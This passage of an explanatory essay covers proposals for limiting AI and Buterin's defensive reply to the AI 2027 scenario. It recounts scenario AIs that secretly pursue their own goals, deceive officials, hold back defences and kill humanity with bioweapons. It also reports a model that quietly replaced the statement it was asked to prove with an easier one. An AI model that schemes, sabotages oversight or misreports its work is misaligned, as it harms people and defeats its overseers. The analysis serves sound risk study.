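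### Plan A

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, goes much further than a pause. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move almost all of them into data centres that both countries can audit. *Introducing Plan A* says the largest data centres are easy to find because they are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as entire power plants produce. Inspectors would find most of the remaining chips through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips this way.

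The two countries would then jointly set a ceiling on what AI systems can do, starting in the early 2030s, and raise it at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts and put those AIs to work on alignment, inside data centres built to contain them. They would hand some powers of government to AI only once they were very certain it was aligned, perhaps around 2040.

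Plan A covers the old chips that Buterin's lock would miss, and it lets inspectors stop one dangerous project while ordinary services continue. But it requires far more surveillance, because its auditors must know what the machines are doing, while the lock only checks whether three signatures are valid. The technology for that surveillance was not ready in July 2026, and Alexander expected it to take another one to two years. The plan also gives most of the power to two governments, with other countries as observers whose role falls short of a vote, whereas Buterin wanted to limit everyone equally.

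A secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips would be about six doublings behind the total, close to the setback from a 99% cut. The planners calculate that it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. If they are right, a pause of one or two years could work despite a fair amount of cheating. But their estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve, and Alexander warns that such deals become impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI.

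He also worries that the deal would collapse. The nuclear treaty with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after its suspension in 2023. Buterin's pause has to hold for a much shorter time, but the agreement to install and respect the locks would have to last for years before anyone used them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers, and thinks the plan is valuable mainly because it might persuade world leaders to shut down AI development entirely.

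### The limits OpenAI's leaders proposed

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. They gave a reason that resembles Buterin's worry about the Culture. Even with perfect alignment, they wrote, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

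A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure for a limit, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. Perplexity is precise and takes little computation to measure, but it does not capture everything that makes an AI dangerous. A developer could train a model to plan and act alone for longer without making it any better at predicting text.

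Limits of this kind would apply before an emergency, so nobody would have to recognise a last-minute warning, and existing services could keep running. But a laboratory could break its promise by secretly starting a training run. Buterin's lock is meant to prevent this, and it would also work on developers who never promised anything, provided their chips have the lock.

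## The reply to AI 2027 on engineered disease

If pauses and shared limits fail, people may have to survive a hostile superintelligence. In 2023 Buterin feared that such an AI could kill everyone, even on Mars. In July 2025 he argued in *My response to AI 2027* that killing everyone would be much harder than many people assume. He was disputing the darker of AI 2027's two endings, in which an AI wipes out humanity with engineered germs.

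### How humanity dies in the scenario

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-4, an AI researcher that secretly pursues its own goals. The evidence against Agent-4 is worrying but inconclusive, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In late 2027 a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

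In AI 2027, Agent-5 wins people's trust by being useful. By mid-2028 it far surpasses human geniuses in every field, advises senior officials and manages the building of robot factories. The factories produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same case about America in Beijing. After an arms race, the two countries make peace in 2029 by replacing their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which has no rival. It is supposed to want everyone to flourish, but it inherits the goals of the two AIs that designed it.

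In AI 2027, Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. Once these have infected almost everyone, it triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

In the other ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain goes back to AIs that people can monitor and humanity survives, though a small committee ends up with enormous power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors admitted that writing about such capable AIs is like predicting the chess moves of a much better player. They still told a specific story because they thought a vague claim that the AI would find some way to win would teach readers less.

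### The charge of one-sided progress

Buterin set aside two common disputes about the scenario: how soon superintelligence will arrive, and whether it is dangerous by default. He accepted for the sake of argument that Consensus-1 exists and wants people dead, and asked whether it could kill them.

Buterin's central objection to AI 2027 is that its leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's economy and defences stay roughly where they were. Yet the scenario's own infographic includes cures for cancer and ageing, as well as mind uploading, by 2029. Buterin agreed that many of his proposed defences would be unrealistic in the world of 2025, where governments still do much of their work on paper. But he argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then.

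Kokotajlo saw no contradiction. He imagined that in 2028 the leading companies buy, merge with or crush their competitors. People still get the cures, but nearly all the inventions come from AIs made by OpenBrain or DeepCent. He conceded that the scenario had not spelled this out.

The second-strongest AI in AI 2027, DeepCent's, is also misaligned and makes a deal with the strongest. Buterin's claim that powerful technology would help defenders as well as attackers therefore holds only if someone independent of Consensus-1 has that technology. In the scenario, no one does by the time the attack begins, so the dispute is partly about how likely that is.

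### The arithmetic of three defences

Buterin proposed three ways to slow an airborne disease. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light (UVC) would clean the air. Sensors would let people find out within hours that they were infected. New treatments would strengthen the immune system and be easier to make locally than Covid vaccines were. He expected easy gains in immunity because humans evolved when they numbered about 8 million and spent most of their time outdoors. This argument is loose, since a more active immune system can also damage the body.

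He guessed that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, early warning and quarantine by 3, and stronger immunity by 1.5. Each defence acts on the infections that the others let through, so the factors multiply to 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5), which is within the 10- to 20-fold range he gave for the total.

Whether that is enough depends on the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if defences bring this number below 1. The usual estimate for measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, is 12 to 18.

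| Cut in transmission | Measles, if R₀ is 12 | Measles, if R₀ is 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 18-fold | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 20-fold | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Buterin wrote that his defences would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. A 20-fold cut in transmission would do that, and an 18-fold cut would just about do it, but a 10-fold cut would not. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, *z*, satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*), where *R* is the reproduction number after the cut. About 31% of people catch it if *R* is 1.2, and about 73% if *R* is 1.8.

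These figures also assume that the defences are in place everywhere. Suppose a defence that cuts transmission by a factor of *k* covers only a share *p* of the encounters in which people would otherwise catch the disease. The fraction of transmission that remains is 1 − *p* + *p*/*k*. The results below apply this formula to all three defences, with gaps in different places.

| Coverage of each defence | Total cut | Measles, if R₀ is 12 | Measles, if R₀ is 18 |
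|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 80% | 7.3-fold | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.67 | 1.0 |

Half coverage would still stop an ordinary flu season, because each case usually infects fewer than two other people. But stopping measles takes about 92% coverage, even on the lower estimate. The gaps would probably overlap, since a town that cannot afford filters is unlikely to have sensors. If the same 10% of encounters lack all three defences, the total cut falls from 11-fold to less than 7-fold.

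Defence is harder still against an intelligent attacker. If the sensors fail to recognise a germ, the factor of 3 is lost and only a 6-fold cut remains. A designer might also make a germ more contagious than measles, and Buterin's claim covers only diseases that already exist. A reproduction number below 1 also doesn't protect people whom the attacker infects directly. At 0.67, every person infected by the original release leads to about three cases in total, so an AI with enough drones could do enormous damage without an epidemic. Infecting everyone that way would still be very hard, and that is the outcome Buterin was arguing against.

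Buterin said his factors were far from the theoretical best. *The four pillars*, a proposal for countering catastrophic pandemics, multiplies protections in a similar way. If everyone wears a mask that cuts both the germs they breathe out and the germs they breathe in by a factor of 100, the combined reduction is 10,000-fold. That would probably stop any airborne germ, as long as people wear the masks. The proposal assumes they would if infection meant certain death. In AI 2027 nobody has symptoms until the spray, so people would have no reason to put masks on without a warning.

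### What air cleaning achieves so far

Buterin's factor for air has the most evidence of his three. Kraprayoon (2022), in *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*, estimated that widespread ventilation, filtration and ultraviolet light would reduce transmission of a measles-like germ by 68%, or about 3.1-fold, which is not far from Buterin's 4. Using 3.1 in his calculation gives a total of about 14, enough for measles at the low end of its range but not at the high end. But the estimate is shaky. In *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks revised*, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities called parts of their earlier version misleading or mathematically underspecified.

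Trials with real people have found much smaller effects. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 91 English care homes to receive portable filters or carry on as usual. Residents with filters in their bedrooms and shared rooms had 0.99 respiratory infections each per winter, against 1.04 for similar residents in the other homes. The adjusted ratio was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.33). This result is compatible with a useful reduction of a quarter or a third, or with no reduction, but not with a fourfold cut.

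Two air-quality scientists, Joseph Allen and Linsey Marr, calculated that the nursing-home purifiers cleaned a roomful of air only once or twice an hour, according to CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five times an hour. Staff recorded the purifiers in use on a median of 97% of days, but Allen doubted that they were always running. One resident urinated into a purifier, and another kept switching off the nearest one because he disliked wasting electricity.

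The critics have a good case that stronger filters would work better. But Hay and colleagues had chosen low settings because residents disliked noise and cold air, and they did not think more powerful machines would have been acceptable. Money was a smaller obstacle, since they estimated that 15 filters in each of England's care homes would cost up to £154 million over five years. Buterin's plan needs equipment that removes far more virus and that people will leave switched on for years while nothing seems wrong.

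Ultraviolet light is quieter, and it can deliver the equivalent of many more air changes. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) tested it in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian care homes, but not in the bedrooms, alternating periods with the lamps on and off. Infections were 9% lower with the lamps on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate analysis of the trend over 110 weeks, the reduction was 12.2% and statistically significant, but the researchers added this analysis after the pandemic had disrupted their original plan.

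A newer type, far-UVC, can shine on people safely within exposure limits. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared two Danish care homes that had the lamps with ten that did not. In the home with lamps only in its common rooms, the rate of infections treated in hospital was 88% lower. In the home that also had lamps in residents' rooms, it was 31% lower, but the uncertainty range included a doubling of the rate. Adding lamps should not have reduced the benefit, so something other than the lamps probably explains part of the 88% figure. The trial was not randomised, its count included urinary infections, and at least one author was affiliated with the company that made the lamps.

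None of this directly tests Buterin's vision of clean air almost everywhere people go. A care home that cleans its own air still receives infections from staff and visitors who catch them elsewhere. A small reduction in transmission at each step also compounds over a long chain of infections. Even so, a fourfold cut remains a target for engineers, and no trial has yet shown that installing today's equipment achieves it.

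### Detecting a germ nobody has seen

The attack in AI 2027 depends on secrecy, so detection matters at least as much as clean air. PCR, the standard laboratory test during Covid, copies genetic sequences that the tester already knows, so it cannot find an entirely new virus. Buterin wanted machines that sequence whatever genetic material is in the environment. He thought that with enough of these machines, a quietly spreading germ was unlikely to reach the whole world undetected, even if the attacker combined several germs with chemicals that were harmless separately.

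The sequencing technology exists, but most of the wastewater monitoring that began during Covid tests for known viruses. A system that sequences everything has to find a few fragments of a new virus among vast amounts of harmless material, and someone then has to realise that the unfamiliar sequence is dangerous. If infections in a city double every three days, detecting the virus when one person in 1,000 carries it gives about 27 days' warning before half the population is infected, since that takes about nine doublings. Detecting it when one person in 100 carries it gives about 17 days.

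An alarm would not necessarily save people already infected, because Consensus-1 could respond by releasing the spray early. But everyone else would have a chance to isolate, put on masks and look for a treatment.

Personal testing has to do even more to cut transmission by its factor of 3. Quarantine would have to prevent two thirds of the infections that people would otherwise pass on. If 90% of infected people received a warning and obeyed it, the warning would have to come before about 74% of the infections they would otherwise cause. Buterin cited no trial showing that any system can do this, and the people in quarantine would often feel well.

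He also imagined more exotic defences that matched the scenario's assumptions: tiny filters inside the nose and lungs, robot bodies for uploaded minds with backups on Mars, and a wearable device that prints and injects a treatment as soon as a new germ or poison appears. He thought it would be strange if AI had cured ageing by January 2029 but nobody had such a device by mid-2030. These ideas are useful for challenging AI 2027's internal logic, but they offer little help to anyone planning for a future with less advanced technology.

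### Deterrence by partial failure

Buterin thought a full-scale biological war would be extremely dangerous whatever people did, unless they moved their minds into robots. But he argued that defences could help even if they didn't guarantee survival. An AI already in a powerful position would have a lot to lose, so it might not attack if the attack was very likely to fail at least partly.

A simple calculation shows when this works. Let *V* be how much the AI values carrying on as it is, *W* how much it values complete victory, and *F* how much it values the result of a failed attack. If *p* is its chance of success, an attack is worthwhile only if

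*p* > (*V* − *F*)/(*W* − *F*).

Suppose not attacking is worth 90 to the AI, a successful attack 100 and a failed one 20. The AI should attack only if its chance of success is above 70/80, or 87.5%. Defences that lower that chance from 99% to 80% would then deter the attack, even though it would probably still have succeeded.

The result depends heavily on what happens after a failed attack. If the survivors could do little to punish the AI, failure might still be worth 85 to it. The threshold would then fall to 5/15, or 33%, and the same defences would no longer deter it. Filters and sensors reduce the chance of success, but failure leaves the AI much worse off only if survivors can strike back or switch it off.

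In his reply, Kokotajlo accepted that reality would probably be messier than the scenario, which he and his co-authors had kept simple partly to save space. He also accepted that defences might prevent a country from being defeated in a single attack, but argued that it would still have to win the war that followed. In his example, France would have to protect its power grid and networks from hackers and also defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

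Buterin listed three conditions that have to hold for his defences to protect more than a small group of enthusiasts:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run the world's physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control all of them.
2. Consensus-1 cannot immediately hack and disable the defences of every other country or city.
3. Consensus-1 does not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

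He thought the first condition might or might not be met. Some police forces today are local and others answer to a national command, and AI may force governments to rebuild them all. The rebuilt forces could depend on a single supplier, such as the data company Palantir, or use open-source, locally made equipment. The other two conditions, on hacking and persuasion, needed separate arguments.

In the scenario, the first condition fails well before 2030. Agent-5 is inside the American military in 2028, and by 2029 Consensus-1 has replaced it on all of America's chips. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Lukas Finnveden suggested that a government might buy AI for different military units from different companies. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could arm itself in a way that was safe even if all of OpenBrain's AIs were misaligned. He did not expect the country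 to do so, because doing so would slow the race with China and officials had already decided to trust the AIs.

### What a cleverer attacker would do

Several people on LessWrong thought Buterin had refuted one plan but that the danger remained. Abram Demski, a researcher, argued that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any a human could describe. Another commenter, Cody Albert, similarly argued that the scenario uses a bioweapon because readers can picture it, and that nobody can name the most likely method without thinking like a superintelligence.

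This objection can't be answered by listing more defences, but it doesn't make all defences useless. An air filter protects against any airborne germ, though an AI could also attack by other routes. A commenter called Viliam suggested that an AI could poison the water, turn household appliances into weapons and send drones after the survivors at the same time as it released the germ. It could also keep a list of everyone who used air filters and shoot them.

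Buterin acknowledged that his biological defences did not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise). He replied that neither could produce a sudden, clean victory, and that it was easier to see how defenders could use similar technology against them. This reply is less reassuring for mirror life than for drones. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* argues that cheap protective equipment, filters and UVC would remove most of the existential risk from biology if they were everywhere, but it names mirror bacteria as a possible direct cause of extinction.

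### Who builds the defences

Demski's other objection is more damaging. In the scenario, the best AIs all belong to one coalition, so any advanced defence would come from the AIs it was meant to stop. They could fail to invent it, or supply a bad version. Kokotajlo expected them to do this without looking suspicious. He compared them with OpenAI, which could spend heavily on reforms that would limit its own power but doesn't. Few people treat this as proof of bad intentions, because they disagree about which reforms it should make. In the same way, Consensus-1 could fund many impressive defensive projects and leave out the ones that would stop it.

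The researcher Tom Davidson thought such sabotage might be caught. Employees who wanted to survive could ask an early AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts thought of something excellent that the AI had left out, that would be evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. Davidson admitted that a company was unlikely to make that much effort. After an exchange with Finnveden, Kokotajlo accepted that things would go differently if everyone at OpenBrain wanted the defences and distrusted the AI, but he had imagined leaders who trusted it.

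Davidson's test works better for simple inventions than for advanced ones. Human experts know that clean air matters and can measure whether a filter removes particles. They would struggle to notice the absence of an idea that no human has had, or a hidden flaw in a device that injects drugs. The objection therefore counts strongly against Buterin's wearable printer but only weakly against filters and lamps, which people can make and check without advanced AI.

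Independent AIs would solve much of the problem if they were good enough. Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly rival could prepare defences against any particular plan quickly enough, but feared that a rival six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI could find a strategy the rival had missed or sabotage the rival's work. He would have been more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expected making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that. Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine, since both a takeover and the physical defences against it would take years.

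The scenario's dates partly support Davidson. Agent-5 appears in November 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030, about 31 months later, so an AI six months behind would have about 25 months to prepare. That is a long time for machines that can build a robot economy. But it helps only if the rival stays independent until the attack, and the leader has the same 25 months to take it over.

### Waiting, and starting early

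Consensus-1 also has no reason to hurry. In AI 2027 it waits longer than people would expect before its betrayal, because more power makes success more certain and each peaceful week makes people trust it more. This weakens the argument from deterrence, because deterrence could postpone the attack without preventing it. An AI that needs an 87.5% chance of success and has only 80% can spend another year arming, discouraging people from preparing and quietly weakening their defences.

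Delay helps defenders only if defenses are improving faster than attacks. Buterin thought his approach became more promising the longer superintelligence took to arrive, and Kokotajlo agreed. But defenders benefit much more from extra years before superintelligence than from extra years under it, because before it arrives people can still decide what gets built.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that people would use those years well. He had not yet read Buterin's essay when he asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead where he could find an AI to talk someone out of a psychosis caused by another AI, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that Covid had not led to a ban on research that makes germs more dangerous or to massive investment in defences. The English trial gives his doubt some support, since only five of the 91 care homes were already using an air filter when they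 applied. However, the trial turned away homes that would not give up their existing filters.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, ending around 2035, with a page on defences that people could start building now, a page on where the story changes, and up to three pages on how the misaligned AIs then fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would have trouble with timing, because nobody would be able to build the most advanced defences until 2028, and by then Agent-5 might already be undermining whoever tried. Filters, lamps and sequencing machines largely avoid this problem, because work on them can begin before any such AI exists, but they are the defences that an AI with an army could most easily get around.

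Even a successful defence would not address the other half of Buterin's original fear, which was human disempowerment. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Buterin's scenario "still ends in disempowerment" if everything goes well, because AIs would still make all the important decisions. A reader replied that most people already depend on thousands of experts they never meet and cannot control, so they would lose little by handing decisions to an aligned AI. Buterin could not easily use that reply, because he had objected in 2023 to people living as pets.

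## Whether defence can hold against hacking and persuasion

Buterin's biological defences, such as filters and sensors, would work only if a hostile AI couldn't switch them off or persuade people not to install them. He noted that pessimists tend to assume neither can be prevented. In *My response to AI 2027* he disagreed, because he expected defenders to have powerful AI too. Programmers could use it to remove the flaws that hackers exploit, and ordinary people could use it to check what others tell them.

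### Why Buterin expects secure software

Many professionals think computer security is a lost cause, and that people can only patch flaws as they turn up and deter attackers by keeping their own stockpile of exploitable flaws. Buterin compared this outlook to the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which a cyberattack disables almost every human ship and only those without networked technology survive. But he expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run.

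Buterin's main reason for thinking defence can hold against hacking is that developers can inspect their software before anyone else sees it. If good AI bug-finders are publicly available, a developer can run one on every new version and fix what it finds. An attacker who later runs the same tool on the released program finds nothing. Buterin conceded that an attacker would do very well in the short term if no one else had such a tool.

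He also pointed to a downward trend in bugs per thousand lines of code. The trendline came from a survey that GPT Deep Research, an AI research tool, compiled for him, and it assumes that programmers use the best security techniques available. This is weak evidence because such tools can misread their sources and many programmers don't use those techniques. A count of known bugs also leaves out undiscovered bugs, which a better bug-finder would reveal.

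Even a very low rate of bugs leaves many in a large program. If careful programmers leave one serious flaw per 100,000 lines, a system of 30 million lines would contain about 300, while a program of 10,000 lines would have roughly a 90% chance of containing none. Buterin therefore emphasised keeping the code that people have to trust small, and sandboxing, which means giving other programs access only to what they need.

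He expected two kinds of bug to persist. Some arise because human intentions are complicated and it is hard to work out what people want a program to do. Others will remain in software that doesn't protect anything important, because companies would rather add features than remove every flaw. He argued that neither kind affects whether an attacker can take control of "the thing keeping us alive".

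Even flawless software may be insecure if someone has altered the chip it runs on. Buterin wanted manufacturers to build checks into the production of critical hardware from the start, so that buyers could confirm what they had received. As a starting point, he cited IRIS, the verification project he also had in mind for treaty inspectors.

He also argued from AI 2027's own assumptions. The scenario has 100 million superintelligent AI copies thinking 2,400 times as fast as people. If they could not write code without these flaws, he wrote, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario supposes. This is a good argument that such code would be possible, but in the scenario the copies work for the attacker.

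### Proofs and their gaps

Formal verification offers more certainty than a search for bugs. A programmer states mathematically what a program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the code does it. Such proofs have existed for nearly 60 years, but few programmers used them because they are so tedious to write. Buterin (2026) argued in *A shallow dive into formal verification*, published on 18 May, that AI removes this obstacle. A model can write both the code and the proof, and the checker will reject the proof if it is faulty. People then have to read only the statement that the model proved.

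People still have to read the statement that the AI proves, though. Buterin recounted that Leanstral, an open model small enough to run on his laptop, once replaced the statement he had given it to prove with an easier one.

He also described failures by human experts. In 2011 researchers found bugs in CompCert, a formally verified compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). It could produce an instruction containing a number too large for the space available, because its designers had assumed that the next program to process its output would catch such numbers. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that a partly verified library produced different keys and signatures on different computers from the same input, because of a fault in a part whose proof was unfinished. A proof about software can also miss physical leaks, such as fluctuations in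 a device's electrical signals that may let someone a few metres away work out a secret key.

Buterin accepted that no proof can show that a program does what people want, since nobody can write down everything they want. He recommended stating the same intention in several ways and having a computer check that the statements agree. He expected software to divide into a small, heavily verified core, such as the central part of an operating system, and a large outer region of code that AI writes hastily and that has few permissions. If the outer region fails, the core should still protect the user's money and data.

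There is a political reason to want this to work. If security depends on outspending the attacker on AI, only large organisations will be safe, and everyone else will need one of them for protection. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting all the wolves. Kokotajlo replied that hunting the wolves is sometimes the only option. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour, and he thought superintelligence likewise required making sure the strongest AIs were trustworthy. The comparison is weaker for software, because once a verified program exists, anyone can copy it at almost no cost.

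### The transition in 2026

Attackers and defenders both gained from better bug-finding in 2026. AI flagged 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in April, according to CMC Crypto News' *Vitalik Says AI Formal Verification Can Harden Crypto*. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, concluded that the number of defects is limited and that defenders can now find them all. Buterin quoted this to support his view. But Firefox has a large staff to fix its bugs, while much of the world's software has one busy maintainer or none.

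In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier (2026) wrote in May that AI models were finding and exploiting a "deluge" of vulnerabilities in systems designed for a human pace. zkSecurity, a group of security researchers, reported that the cost of finding and exploiting bugs was falling exponentially and that most attackers were adapting faster than most defenders. Programmes that pay outsiders to report bugs were filling up with duplicates and worthless AI-written reports as well as valuable findings, and somebody had to read them all.

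A fix also protects only the people who install it. Suppose a water company installs updates once a month. When attackers needed six weeks to turn news of a flaw into a working attack, the company installed each fix in time. If AI cuts the six weeks to one day, the company is exposed for up to 29 days after each fix, even though the developer has done nothing wrong. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that attackers have already used Claude and GPT models in an attempted intrusion into the water infrastructure of Monterrey, a metropolitan area of more than five million people. Galois works on formal verification, so it has an interest in arguing that patching can't keep up, but the example of monthly updates shows how that could be true.

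CMC Crypto News also reports that Anthropic responded to the danger by restricting access to its model Claude Mythos. This can give chosen defenders time to repair important software before attackers have a comparable tool. But Buterin's long-run argument depends on every developer having a good bug-finder, including volunteers and small firms that are unlikely to be given access. If the restriction became permanent, it would therefore prevent the outcome he expects, even though it helps during the transition.

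In May, Buterin called AI bug-finding a severe but temporary challenge, after which defenders would be better off than before. On 7 September, according to Crowdfund Insider, he repeated on X that he was optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term and that the main problem was getting there.

A hostile AI would also have the most reason to attack during the transition. Even if software eventually becomes secure, that will not help people whose power stations still run twenty-year-old controllers when the AI arrives. In AI 2027, Agent-5 is inside the American military by 2028. To refute that part of the scenario, Buterin would have to show that secure software will reach military networks before then, and his trendline for bugs in the best new code doesn't measure how quickly anyone replaces the old code.

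### When the mathematics gives way

The two exceptions Buterin gave in July 2025 don't cover another weakness. Proofs about encrypted software usually assume that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. One project he described in May proves that an eavesdropper who can tell a secret key made by the messaging app Signal from a random one could also solve such a problem. If AI finds a fast way to solve it, the proof will still be valid, but it will no longer show that messages are secure.

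Buterin made his September remarks in reply to Liron Shapira, an investor and commentator on AI risk. Shapira gave a 50% chance that the price of Bitcoin would fall by half or more within two years because AI had undermined confidence in its security. Buterin disagreed. He saw only a "tiny" chance of a break in Bitcoin's hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints, and expected Bitcoin to cope well with any problem that did not require its users to agree on new rules. About 90% of his wealth is in cryptocurrency, so he stood to lose a lot if he was wrong, but he also had a reason to want to be right.

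A month later, Buterin was more worried about lattice-based cryptography. On 8 October he warned that AI-assisted research might uncover weaknesses in it, as Ishtiaque (2026) reported in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*. Lattices are the basis of several methods meant to withstand quantum computers, which could eventually break much of today's encryption. A flaw in lattice-based methods would affect these replacements before people had finished installing them. Buterin advised developers to reduce their exposure to vulnerable methods, but told cryptocurrency holders not to rush to move their funds.

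On 2 December the cybersecurity agency CISA, the White House cyber office and the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged a rapid upgrade. The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in The Record that it also told them to remove several older methods, including some that websites commonly use. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and OpenAI, supported the guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare" in Paoletto's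 *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

The discoveries behind the warning remain secret. They are separate from some lattice research that Anthropic had published on 30 November, though the two are easy to confuse. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, explains that outside cryptographers found the published work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. On 3 December NIST, which sets the civilian standards, named no algorithm but said it was still confident in its post-quantum methods and would soon set a faster timetable for retiring the older ones.

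Experts have had to guess at the rest. Soghoian reports that Valsorda studied which methods the NSA had flagged and inferred that the discovery may be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but cryptographers use that word for much smaller weaknesses than most people imagine. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. The experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to change over quickly.

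If Valsorda is right, the discovery does not contradict what Buterin said about Bitcoin in September, because elliptic curves and hash functions are different parts of the system. But Bitcoin's signatures also rely on an elliptic curve, and users would have to agree on new rules to replace it, which is the kind of problem Buterin had set aside.

The December news is mixed for the wider argument. The companies that made the discoveries told the government, and replacement encryption methods already existed, so in this case defenders seem to have learned of the weakness first, as Buterin hoped. But a developer could not have found this weakness by checking code more carefully, and changing the encryption in every phone, bank and website takes years. New methods also won't protect old messages that somebody has already recorded. Soghoian fears that a rushed change could itself take down important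 systems.

Defence also depended on who made new discoveries first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warned that some future discoveries could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. This is awkward for d/acc, because a few companies and intelligence agencies now know which defences are weak and everyone else has to trust them. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, drew the more practical lesson that being ready means being able to switch encryption methods quickly without relying on any single one. That is more modest than the security Buterin's word "endgame" suggests, because people would have to keep replacing their defences.

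### An adviser against a persuader

An AI that could convince people there was nothing to defend against, or that anyone building defences was a criminal, would not need to hack anything. In 2023 Buterin compared people controlling an AI to an eight-year-old who owns an adult slave, and thought the adult could probably talk the child into signing a release. In 2025 he proposed, in effect, giving people capable advisers of their own.

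The lawyer is an AI that runs on the user's device, is explicitly loyal to the user, and would look for manipulation in what they read and hear. Buterin's early example was Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the phone itself. Related tools check web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. He thought companies could improve such tools by selling protection against scams, since a market for it already exists. An analyst only slightly less intelligent than a superintelligent persuader would then help the user deal with that persuader.

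He also wanted a less uniform information system. He welcomed people's move away from the few platforms where everyone used to read the same things, even though the process is chaotic. A persuader that controls one dominant platform can reach everyone on it, while in many separate communities it is more likely that someone will question a false story. But fragmentation gives less protection against an AI that can hold a separate conversation with every person. It may also leave people without a shared source they trust for real warnings.

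Research on today's chatbots gives this plan some support. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This helps a defensive AI, which can check facts, but it would have more trouble with a persuader that made only true statements and left out inconvenient facts.

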